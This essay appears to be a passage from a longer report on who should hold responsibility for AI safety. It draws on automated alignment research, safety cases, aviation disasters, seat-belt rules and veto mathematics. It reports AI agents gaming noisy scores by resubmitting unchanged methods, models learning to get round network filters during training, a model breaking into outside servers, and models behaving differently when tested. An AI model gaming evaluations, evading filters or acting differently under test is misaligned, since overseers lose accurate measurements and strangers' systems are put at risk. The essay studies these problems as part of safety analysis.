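Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a larger experiment for Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures of AI models, including deception, leaks of private information, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with the user). For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed ways to train the behaviour out of a small open-weight model.

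Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five standard tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged its knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents saw one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen.

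Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had published on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The experimenters implemented the ideas and scored them on the same tests. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

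However, the agents had a large advantage because they could improve their methods after seeing the scores, while each researcher submitted a design without learning how it performed. Anthropic therefore treats the result less as a direct comparison than as support for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the winner's curse inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, which suggests that the researchers badly needed a second attempt.

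For deception, the size of the agents' lead over the human researchers depends on which results are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents' best results from several runs closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 percent. But Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Even so, each agent cost only about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computing power for training, while a researcher would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day. If a developer can buy 150 tested proposals for less than that, it may need fewer outsiders to suggest methods.

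*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that alignment already had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. The paper's agents were useful because they ran experiments as well as proposing ideas. If they had only written proposals, they would have added to the number already waiting for human attention.

Anthropic suggested in April that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them. The August experiment supports this in part. Scoring took little work, but only because people had already built and checked the tests. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, the winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. It closed only 2 percent on a second test and made the model worse on a third, so a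 developer relying on the first test alone would have chosen a nearly useless measure in the belief that it was excellent.

Even with good tests, small differences in score require judgement. Chen and colleagues also took methods from different positions in the deception and prompt injection rankings and tested the trained models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On deception, where lower scores are safer, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, the middle one 5.4 and the winner 5.7. They tested only four methods for each type of failure, so they treat the pattern as an open question, but searching for the very best method seems to have added little.

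The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent tried to exploit noise in the scores by resubmitting an unchanged method, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these resubmissions reached the top three for its failure. Human contestants could do the same in any contest with unlimited entries, but an AI agent can do it hundreds of times at almost no cost.

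Proposals that are easy to produce may also lack variety. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same published technique. Starting the agents from human researchers' ideas didn't improve their results, and when five agents on the jailbreak problem started from five different human ideas, they converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts. The human ideas were not especially unusual either, according to novelty ratings by AI models. Chen and colleagues then accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as surprising. In the simulated conversations, the resulting method was much safer than the ordinary one for power seeking but less safe for sycophancy. Asking for novelty can therefore help, but the resulting methods still need to be tested.

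The network problem would be harder to automate than any of the ten failures, because the dangerous behaviour may be rare. If a model contacts a forbidden computer in one task out of 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without an incident to be 95 percent confident that a new measure has brought the rate below that. Long tasks make each trial expensive, and the model might behave differently if it recognises a test. Agents could suggest hundreds of network controls in a day, but engineers would have no quick way to rank them.

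Outsiders may therefore help more by proposing tests than remedies. A security specialist who has investigated real break-ins could describe a route a model might take from an approved website to someone else's server. The engineers could build that route into their training environment and measure how often models take it. AI agents could then look for ways to close it.

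## Why the builders are held responsible for safety

When a security specialist suggests a test and an AI agent finds a way to pass it, an engineer at the company still has to build the remedy into the system, and the company is responsible if it fails. Dangerous industries have long placed this responsibility on whoever builds or runs the equipment, mainly because the necessary knowledge is hard to transfer, safety depends on the whole design, and people neglect duties they share with many others.

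### Knowledge that is hard to move

The management scholar von Hippel (1994), in *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defines the stickiness of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same information can therefore be sticky for one person and not for another. For example, an outsider could learn little from a log of a model's network requests without knowing what each training task was for, while the engineer who wrote the tasks might understand it at a glance.

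Some knowledge is hard to pass on because the people who have it cannot put it into words. Swimmers stay afloat partly because they never completely empty their lungs, though few of them know it. Other knowledge is hard to pass on because nobody can tell in advance which detail will matter. A scientist explained to the sociologist Harry Collins why it was hard to copy another laboratory's gravity wave detector. The technician there might always weigh down freshly glued parts with a physics journal, and his colleague might forget to mention it.

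Von Hippel cites the economist David Teece's study of 26 projects that moved a technology from one country to another. Passing on the know-how accounted for 2 to 59 percent of a project's total cost, and 19 percent on average, not counting machinery or blueprints. A developer may be less helpful to a critic than these companies were to their partners.

When knowledge is too hard to move, people tend to do the work where the knowledge already is. The economic historians David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg studied the projects that three large American research contractors did for clients between 1900 and 1940. Most required little knowledge of the particular client, and Mowery and Rosenberg inferred that companies kept the projects that required more for their own laboratories. An AI developer following the same pattern would hire outsiders to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology,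 but would build its own training monitors.

However, von Hippel's evidence also supports working together. He and Marcie Tyre studied 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards. The machines' designers worked two or three hours' drive from the factory. Solving a problem took about two moves between laboratory and factory on average, and as many as seven. Each fact was easy to carry back, but the designers could not tell which facts they needed until they had watched the machine fail. An outside security specialist and a developer's engineers might need to go back and forth in the same way.

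Von Hippel also counts information as sticky when its owner charges for it. By the same reasoning, a developer that keeps its training logs secret makes its own staff the only people who can use them. Part of the case for insider control therefore rests on outsiders' limited access to information, which insiders could expand.

### Safety as part of the whole design

A consultant cannot make an AI model safe by adding a part to it, because the training that teaches a model to finish a task also teaches it how far to go in doing so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared this to civil engineering, where preventing collapse is part of designing a bridge.

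Suppose a consultant installs an excellent network filter around a model in training, but some of the tasks are impossible without a blocked website. Whenever the model gets round the filter, it completes the task and earns a reward, so training gradually teaches it to get round filters. Only the training team can fix this, by changing the tasks or the way they are scored. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, opposed relying on review boards partly because he thought safety had to come from the people doing the design.

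The argument applies less well to measures outside the model. A separate team could build Anthropic's message filters, for example, without redesigning the model they protect. Not every insider understands the whole system, either. An engineer who makes one part of the training software run faster may know little about the finished model, so someone in the company has to be responsible for how the parts work together.

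### Duties that many people share

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk to one another over an intercom. One voice was a recording of someone who seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. Among those who thought four others were listening, 31 percent did.

If five people each independently have a 31 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent. That is about the same as the chance that one listener who felt solely responsible would get help. Asking five people to watch for an alarm instead of one may therefore raise costs without making a response more likely.

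The students all heard the same cry for help, but people who share responsibility for an AI system may each see a different part of the danger. A developer's engineers may relax because an outside tester has approved the model, while the tester assumes that the engineers have checked everything the tester couldn't see. Making one person responsible doesn't guarantee that the person does the work, but after a mistake such as a badly configured test, that person can't claim it was someone else's job.

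### Operators and safety cases

The first principle in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) is that the prime responsibility for safety rests with the person or organisation responsible for the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. A nuclear plant's operator may hire designers and contractors, who have duties of their own, but it cannot transfer the prime responsibility to them. The agency also calls for an independent regulator, which checks the operator's work without taking it over.

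Safety cases put this division into practice. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety-critical industries were using them before AI developers took an interest. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, Britain required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case and submit it to the safety regulator.

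Under older rules, an inspector might compare a platform with a list of required equipment. An operator could have every item and still run a dangerous platform, because nobody had considered how a leak in one place might start a fire in another. With a safety case, the operator has to explain why the whole platform is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the explanation.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most advanced models, on the principle that they should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model. The comparison with older industries is inexact because an AI developer usually both trains and runs its models, while an airline usually buys its aircraft from another company. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands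 of strangers may run it too.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, for more than thirty years. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod known as XV230 caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely escaped during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The danger had been in the design for decades.

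In *Piper 25*, a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave explained that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5, after years of reorganisation and spending cuts. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, drew it up with the ministry's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. They produced a large amount of paperwork to show that the aircraft was safe, but they missed obvious risks.

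BAE Systems had left many of the hazards marked "Open" and "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. According to Haddon-Cave, the company's representatives gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that they had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. This reassured the project team and QinetiQ. Many people involved also assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for so long, so the safety case became a formality.

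In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He complained, among other things, that military safety cases were too long, used obscure language, were routinely outsourced and lacked input from operators. He had recommended that safety cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that he wanted organisations to bring the work in-house. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

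The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. He particularly welcomed a new independent airworthiness authority and a structure of "duty holders", people personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft under them. The Military Aviation Authority (2014) lists his proposal to rename safety cases among the four rejected, and the armed forces still write safety cases.

BAE Systems, the outsider that wrote the bad safety case, knew the design better than anyone, so insiders would not necessarily have written a good one. But BAE made too little use of the crews and mechanics, who knew how an old aircraft behaved in service. An AI developer that trains and runs its own models has both kinds of knowledge. It could still repeat the mistake by hiring a consultancy to write the safety case, or by having an AI model draft it overnight.

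### How insiders can be wrong together

Keeping the work in-house helps only if the people there are willing to find problems. Shared optimism at an AI company can grow over time, because employees who become alarmed tend to leave, and a late release may lower the value of the stock held by those who stay.

Secret information can make this worse. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger of this when Kissinger was about to enter government. Ellsberg said that an official with access to secrets soon starts to wonder whether people without access would say the same things if they knew more, and after a while stops listening to them. A developer's engineer who knows unpublished results might dismiss an outside critic in the same way, and might be right often enough for it to become a habit.

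Staff sometimes see the problem themselves. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date. The workers, who remained anonymous, said the company added no security measures. If their account is right, the employees who knew about the problem did not have the power to decide what to do about it. Responsibility therefore has to rest with someone who can delay a release, and that person has to listen to the engineers.

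David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blamed the company's culture more than missing rules, and wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Employees can also pass sticky knowledge to outsiders, but companies limit what they may share. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers said they had acted within their duties. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers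 after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, while the researchers warned that the decision could discourage others from speaking openly.

Insiders' priorities can also influence what they call impractical. In the invented network case, the engineer rejects a complete cut-off because some training tasks need the web, which is true. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published four months after the break-in, describes training frontier models with no live internet access as the responsible approach. The company admits that its new safety requirements slow down releases. The outsider's crude suggestion was workable once a developer accepted the slowdown. An engineer who dismissed it in ten minutes would have been judging what her company was willing to give up, as well as the technical problem.

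### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's experience shows what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on a company's own people. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, may authorise a manufacturer's employees to do part of its certification work. This makes some sense, since those employees know the design and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. For the MAX, the FAA delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS, so the people who checked the design for the government depended on Boeing for their salaries.

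Boeing designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, but important FAA officials did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.

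An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees but gave the agency more control over which employees do it.

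Boeing wrote its safety assessment in-house, as Haddon-Cave would have wanted. That didn't help, because the FAA depended on the company to tell it when the design had changed. QinetiQ similarly relied on BAE Systems' account of the Nimrod hazards. A reviewer of an AI safety case would need to read training logs and question engineers, since the safety case may omit the most important hazard.

### What outsiders do better

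Insiders know which safety measures are already in place and which ones failed in unpublished experiments. They also have more computing power and better models to help them. One guess from the AI safety community is that insiders are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing their own company's risks. Nobody has measured this, and such a wide range is little more than an impression. Even if the low end is right, someone who mainly wants to improve a careful developer's safeguards would probably do more good by joining that developer.

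Outsiders are better placed than employees to put pressure on a developer. A developer can dismiss its employees, and many of them have signed confidentiality agreements, whereas an independent researcher can publish an embarrassing result or take it to a minister. Developers may have worked harder to make their models resist jailbreaks, for example, because academics, government testers and hobbyists kept breaking them in public. Officials are also more likely to believe a test by someone with no financial interest in the result.

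Expecting outside criticism can also improve beliefs inside the company. An engineer who expects a hostile expert to read her safety case will look harder for its weak points before she signs it. But this depends on critics understanding the argument, and safety cases will probably become harder to follow as the systems become more complicated.

The balance also depends on the developer. At a company where only a dozen people care about catastrophic risks, they will have no time to invent safeguards as well as install them. Outsiders could develop and test methods on open-weight models, so that the insiders only have to adapt them. At a company with no such people, nobody would adopt the methods, so outsiders could do more by informing the government and the public.

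### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying safety cases to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It argued that developers should not continue any such training of a frontier model without structured safety documents. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models show new and complicated behaviour each time they become more capable.

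The financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work. The training team explains how it will teach the model to behave and how it will contain and monitor it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training. The senior leader in charge of the training is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review.

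Some of the rules apply after training begins. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also needs a plan ready to pause all affected training if someone discovers a new flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a hole in the containment.

Such a process would give the two employees who emailed the executives a formal way to object, and would make one leader responsible for answering. But whoever writes the dissent report works for the same company as the training team and probably owns the same shares. Senior managers also hold the vetoes, and they may feel the most pressure to release a model on time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. He considered the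 full list of measures far better than existing practice, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders mostly check and comment. Auditors are supposed to have enough access to verify a safety case. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the first assessments by four outside groups are meant to complement the company's own cases. After a serious incident, OpenAI would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ended. It also invited comments on the guidelines.

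Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Zvi quotes, objected that OpenAI's proposal assumes the training must happen and promises to minimize incidents. Heelan would allow the training only if the company could guarantee not to interfere with anyone else's systems. OpenAI's engineers are the best people to estimate how likely a model is to break into a stranger's server, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much of this risk the server's owner should bear. Under the guidelines, the owner would hear about a break-in only after it had happened.

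## Precautions imposed without the builders, or by one builder alone

A government could decide how much risk a developer may impose on other people. But officials who write a rule without the engineers' help may miss the danger, and a developer that adopts a strict rule by itself may fall behind less careful rivals.

### How a network rule could fail

Suppose a legislature responds to a break-in by regulating network access during training. Its members don't know which training tasks need the web, or how a model might get from one website to another. They also want a rule an inspector can check in an afternoon. So they require every developer to file a list of at most 100 approved websites and block all others. An inspector can easily count the websites, but would need much longer to find out whether they are safe.

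A developer might then comply in form only. Its list could have exactly 100 entries but include a popular site where programmers store and run code. A model can use that site to send traffic almost anywhere. The inspector would approve the list, and the developer's staff might become less watchful because they had met the legal standard.

The rule could also block a useful project. A team that wants to train a model to recognise malicious websites has to show it thousands of unfamiliar ones. Stored copies are a poor substitute because these sites often show different content to different visitors. The team cannot train the model with only 100 sites, so it gives up.

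Third, a company with offices in several countries may move its web-based training to one where the rule doesn't apply, or hire a contractor there who keeps no proper logs. Just as many models would then reach the open web, but with worse supervision.

Finally, the rule may cause a backlash. Coding assistants trained under it recommend outdated software, and the businesses that pay for them complain. The legislature repeals the rule, and its members are reluctant to vote for another, even a better one.

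A complete cut-off, which OpenAI later favoured, might have worked better as a rule, because an inspector can check that a connection is missing more reliably than that a list is safe. The team studying malicious websites would still lose its project, so the legislature would have to decide whether the protection was worth that loss.

### Yudkowsky's case against regulation

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected failures like these from any law about how to design AI. By "Friendly AI" he meant systems that benefit people and do not harm them. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem, while Congress or a committee would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible (section 6.2.1).

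He thought these would be the wrong guidelines. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", such as a built-in law against harming people. In his view, such proposals wrongly assumed that an AI would naturally want to dominate people and that its designers had to restrain it. He wanted an AI that could find and correct mistakes in its own goals, and he expected lawmakers to see that ability as a loophole.

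Yudkowsky thought a review board could do some good if it was more competent than at least one leading project, even if it understood safety no better than the average researcher. But it would also force its ideas on all the more competent projects, and he expected the harm from that to outweigh the good. He added that official backing for one theory would slow the search for better ones, because researchers would start competing for political influence.

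Yudkowsky compared a law on Friendly AI to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, whose parts can be changed without disturbing the others. Programmers who understand the idea will try to follow it anyway, and a law can only force the rest to write code that looks modular. Inspectors can verify some precautions, such as encrypting the blueprint inside a self-replicating machine, but not whether programmers were honest with themselves about the reasons for a design. He doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a safe AI and also let a court check compliance.

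He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory and were free to judge how well a project was doing. Lists of features and test results could help them but could not replace their judgement. He also opposed banning AI research, because a ban would make it more likely that a fringe group or rogue state had the most advanced project.

His trust in the leading researchers is the weakest part of this argument. In the same work, he noted that more computing power makes AI easier to build but doesn't obviously make safety easier. If money and chips decide who leads, a project can be ahead without understanding safety especially well. He also asked for a guarantee, which is a high standard. A law on car brakes is worth having even though it doesn't prevent every crash. His comparison with modular code has held up better. An inspector who cannot tell from a model's weights what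 it will try to do would have to rely on outward signs that a developer could imitate.

### Hibbard's reply

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that researchers would not be the ones to choose an AI's values. He was responding to the section on regulation (4.2.1 in the edition he cited) in guidelines from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked. Hibbard argued that the most powerful AI would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the owners would decide what it was for. Companies would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Well-meaning researchers would publish or sell their discoveries, or a government might seize them. He argued that only a strong public movement could make these organisations protect everyone's interests, through regulation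 like that for cars and household chemicals.

The two men continued the argument by email under the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis". Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He saw no sense in fighting over whose values to give an AI while nobody knew how to give it any values reliably. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He allowed that ordinary politics might be enough for AI that could not rapidly improve itself and whose design choices officials could understand.

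On 26 May, Hibbard (2003) answered that designers would have to convince regulators that a design was safe, so regulators would not have to work it out unaided. He also argued that outlaw projects would struggle to hide their large computers and skilled staff. But he considered regulation counterproductive at that stage, when no machine was close to real intelligence.

Yudkowsky then challenged him to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome, and said that no advocate of regulation had yet managed to do so.

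Three days later Hibbard (2003) offered a draft. It required any machine that learned and could perform at least *N* operations per second to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. He guessed *N* should be about 10¹⁵, or a million billion.

Hibbard proposed a strict and a milder way to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, and powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate. Under the milder version, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove to the inspectors that they were following the rule. He admitted that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement and that professionals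 would need to refine his ideas.

The part of Hibbard's draft about design illustrates Yudkowsky's point. An inspector could confirm that a machine contained the approved happiness detector. But a machine rewarded for smiling faces might learn to produce smiles in ways nobody wants, and its developer would still have obeyed the law. The threshold is also out of date, because a single advanced AI chip can now perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

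His ideas about enforcement have lasted better because they depend less on a theory of safe design. Officials can count chips, license large projects and send in inspectors without deciding what an AI should value. In September 2026, several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access. That access resembles his milder version of enforcement, although the evaluators have no legal power to stop a project.

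Yudkowsky has since called for an internationally enforced halt to the development of more advanced AI. In 2001 he saw no way to achieve such a ban. The change is consistent with his doubts about design rules, since officials can enforce a halt without knowing how to build a safe AI. But his old concern that work would move to less careful builders still applies if any country with enough chips refuses to join.

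### The seat-belt interlock

A precaution that works technically can still fail politically. In the early 1970s, only 11 to 14 percent of Americans wore seat belts, according to Marist Poll. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with air bags. When it became clear that these would be late, it required, as a stopgap, that every passenger car of the 1974 model year have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. The Detroit Bureau says carmakers had only six months to prepare.

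The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that the agency had funded on interlocks before imposing them. In that study, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 23 percent of trips with no device, about 50 percent with a buzzer and light, and 56 percent with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the device in their own car. The agency therefore had reason to doubt that the results would last, since people are less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own.

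The interlock raised seat belt use at first. In a survey of 19 cities, about 67 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and light. Belt use then fell as many owners disconnected the interlock or found a way around it.

Drivers also complained to Congress. Automotive Fleet reported that the House voted 339 to 49 in mid-August 1974 for a bill to make interlocks optional. President Gerald Ford signed the repeal in October. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he called the system "intensely unpopular" and an unacceptable intrusion by government, though he urged everyone to keep wearing belts. The new law also gave Congress 60 days to veto any future standard for air bags, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*.

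Because of the backlash, the agency replaced the interlock, which had raised belt use, with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a later study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with this reminder wore their shoulder and lap belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder, so the reminder made no measurable difference. The backlash also made air bags harder to require.

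The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) notes that carmakers could have fitted automatic belts but chose interlocks. They also knew how to build the device. The missing knowledge was about drivers, who could no longer move a car a few metres up the driveway without buckling up. In the network example, the engineers who run training tasks every day are in the position of both the drivers and the carmakers. If a filter keeps interrupting their work, they will know how to get round it.

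### Why the air bag rule lasted

In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule requiring carmakers to start fitting automatic protection in 1987 models and to have it in all cars by the 1990 model year. Many began with automatic belts, including shoulder belts that ran along a motorised track. These were awkward and unreliable, and could injure people who forgot to fasten the separate lap belt. The industry then turned to air bags, and by 2004 all light vehicles came with them.

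This time carmakers had years to prepare and could choose the technology. When NHTSA first called for automatic protection, for 1972, it had specified a result. A car had to protect its occupants in a frontal crash into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, which engineers could measure by crashing one. An air bag also required nothing of the driver. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over measures that forced them to wear belts.

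Dole's decision also included an incentive, in that the government might drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population made wearing seat belts compulsory by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied hard for such laws. The states missed the target, but by 1992 the laws covered 93 percent of Americans. Belt use reached 75 percent in 2002, which the Transportation Research Board attributes largely to these laws and their enforcement. Since the laws also forced people to buckle up, compulsion alone cannot explain why the interlock failed.

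It is hard to say which difference mattered most, because public attitudes had changed between the two rules. The automatic belts also show that a company may meet a results-based rule with a poor design, although carmakers could then switch to a better one without waiting for officials to rewrite the rule.

A similar rule for AI might bar any model in training from accessing a computer without the computer owner's permission. One developer could comply by using a stored copy of the web, and another by cutting off internet access completely. However, the regulator would have no test as good as a crash test, because a model, unlike a car, can behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The regulator would also need people who can interpret training logs and incident reports. One way to get that expertise is to let builders help write the rules, as biologists helped write those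 for recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

### When any one reviewer can say no

A precaution can also be a right to block a project. If several reviewers each have a veto, any one of them can block a safe project as well as a dangerous one.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analyse situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want to do good, but each may misjudge the action's value. A harmful action goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value enough, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. In one version of their model, the chance of this happening reaches about 50 percent with only four people.

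The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member can block a good action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A veto can stop a precaution as well as a project, as when California's governor rejected an AI safety bill in 2024.

Suppose five reviewers examine a proposed training run, and each independently objects by mistake to 10 percent of sound projects. If one objection is enough to block a project, a sound one has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, chance of being blocked. If blocking takes a majority, the chance is below 1 percent. If a project has a fatal flaw that each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of spotting, the chance of blocking it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent, with a single veto and 68 percent with a majority. Requiring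 two objections puts both probabilities between those of the other two rules.

| Objections needed to block | Sound projects blocked | Fatally flawed projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 | 8% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 68% |

The best rule depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one project in ten has a fatal flaw, majority rule is best when missing a flaw is less than about 3 times as bad as blocking a sound project. Requiring two objections is best when missing a flaw is between about 3 and 38 times as bad, and a single veto is best above that.

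A single objection should be enough to block a step when a mistaken objection would cause only a short delay but a missed flaw could cause a disaster, especially when nobody can undo the step. A developer can restart a training run after a two-week pause, but it cannot recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. A single veto is harder to defend if the block is permanent or if the project is itself a safety measure.

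These figures also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. The senior leaders who can each veto an OpenAI training run see the same documents, so they may all miss the same flaw. In that case, five vetoes would block fewer sound projects than the table suggests but would give little more protection than one.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) recommend that people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts alone. If they still disagree, a lone objector should consider why everyone else approved and require stronger grounds before blocking. Another remedy is to leave the decision to the group or an existing institution while continuing to disagree, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A review panel could combine these ideas by letting any member pause a training run for a week but requiring a second member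 to stop it for good.

Deferring to the group can also be dangerous. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to people who were right to act alone, including Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that following their principle of deferring to the group might not have worked out well overall throughout history. At an AI company, colleagues' approval should count for less against a lone objector if they all have the same reasons to want the project to go ahead.

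### One developer acting alone

A developer can also impose a precaution on itself. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched more dangerous model abilities with stricter safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original version implied that the company would pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment.

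The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

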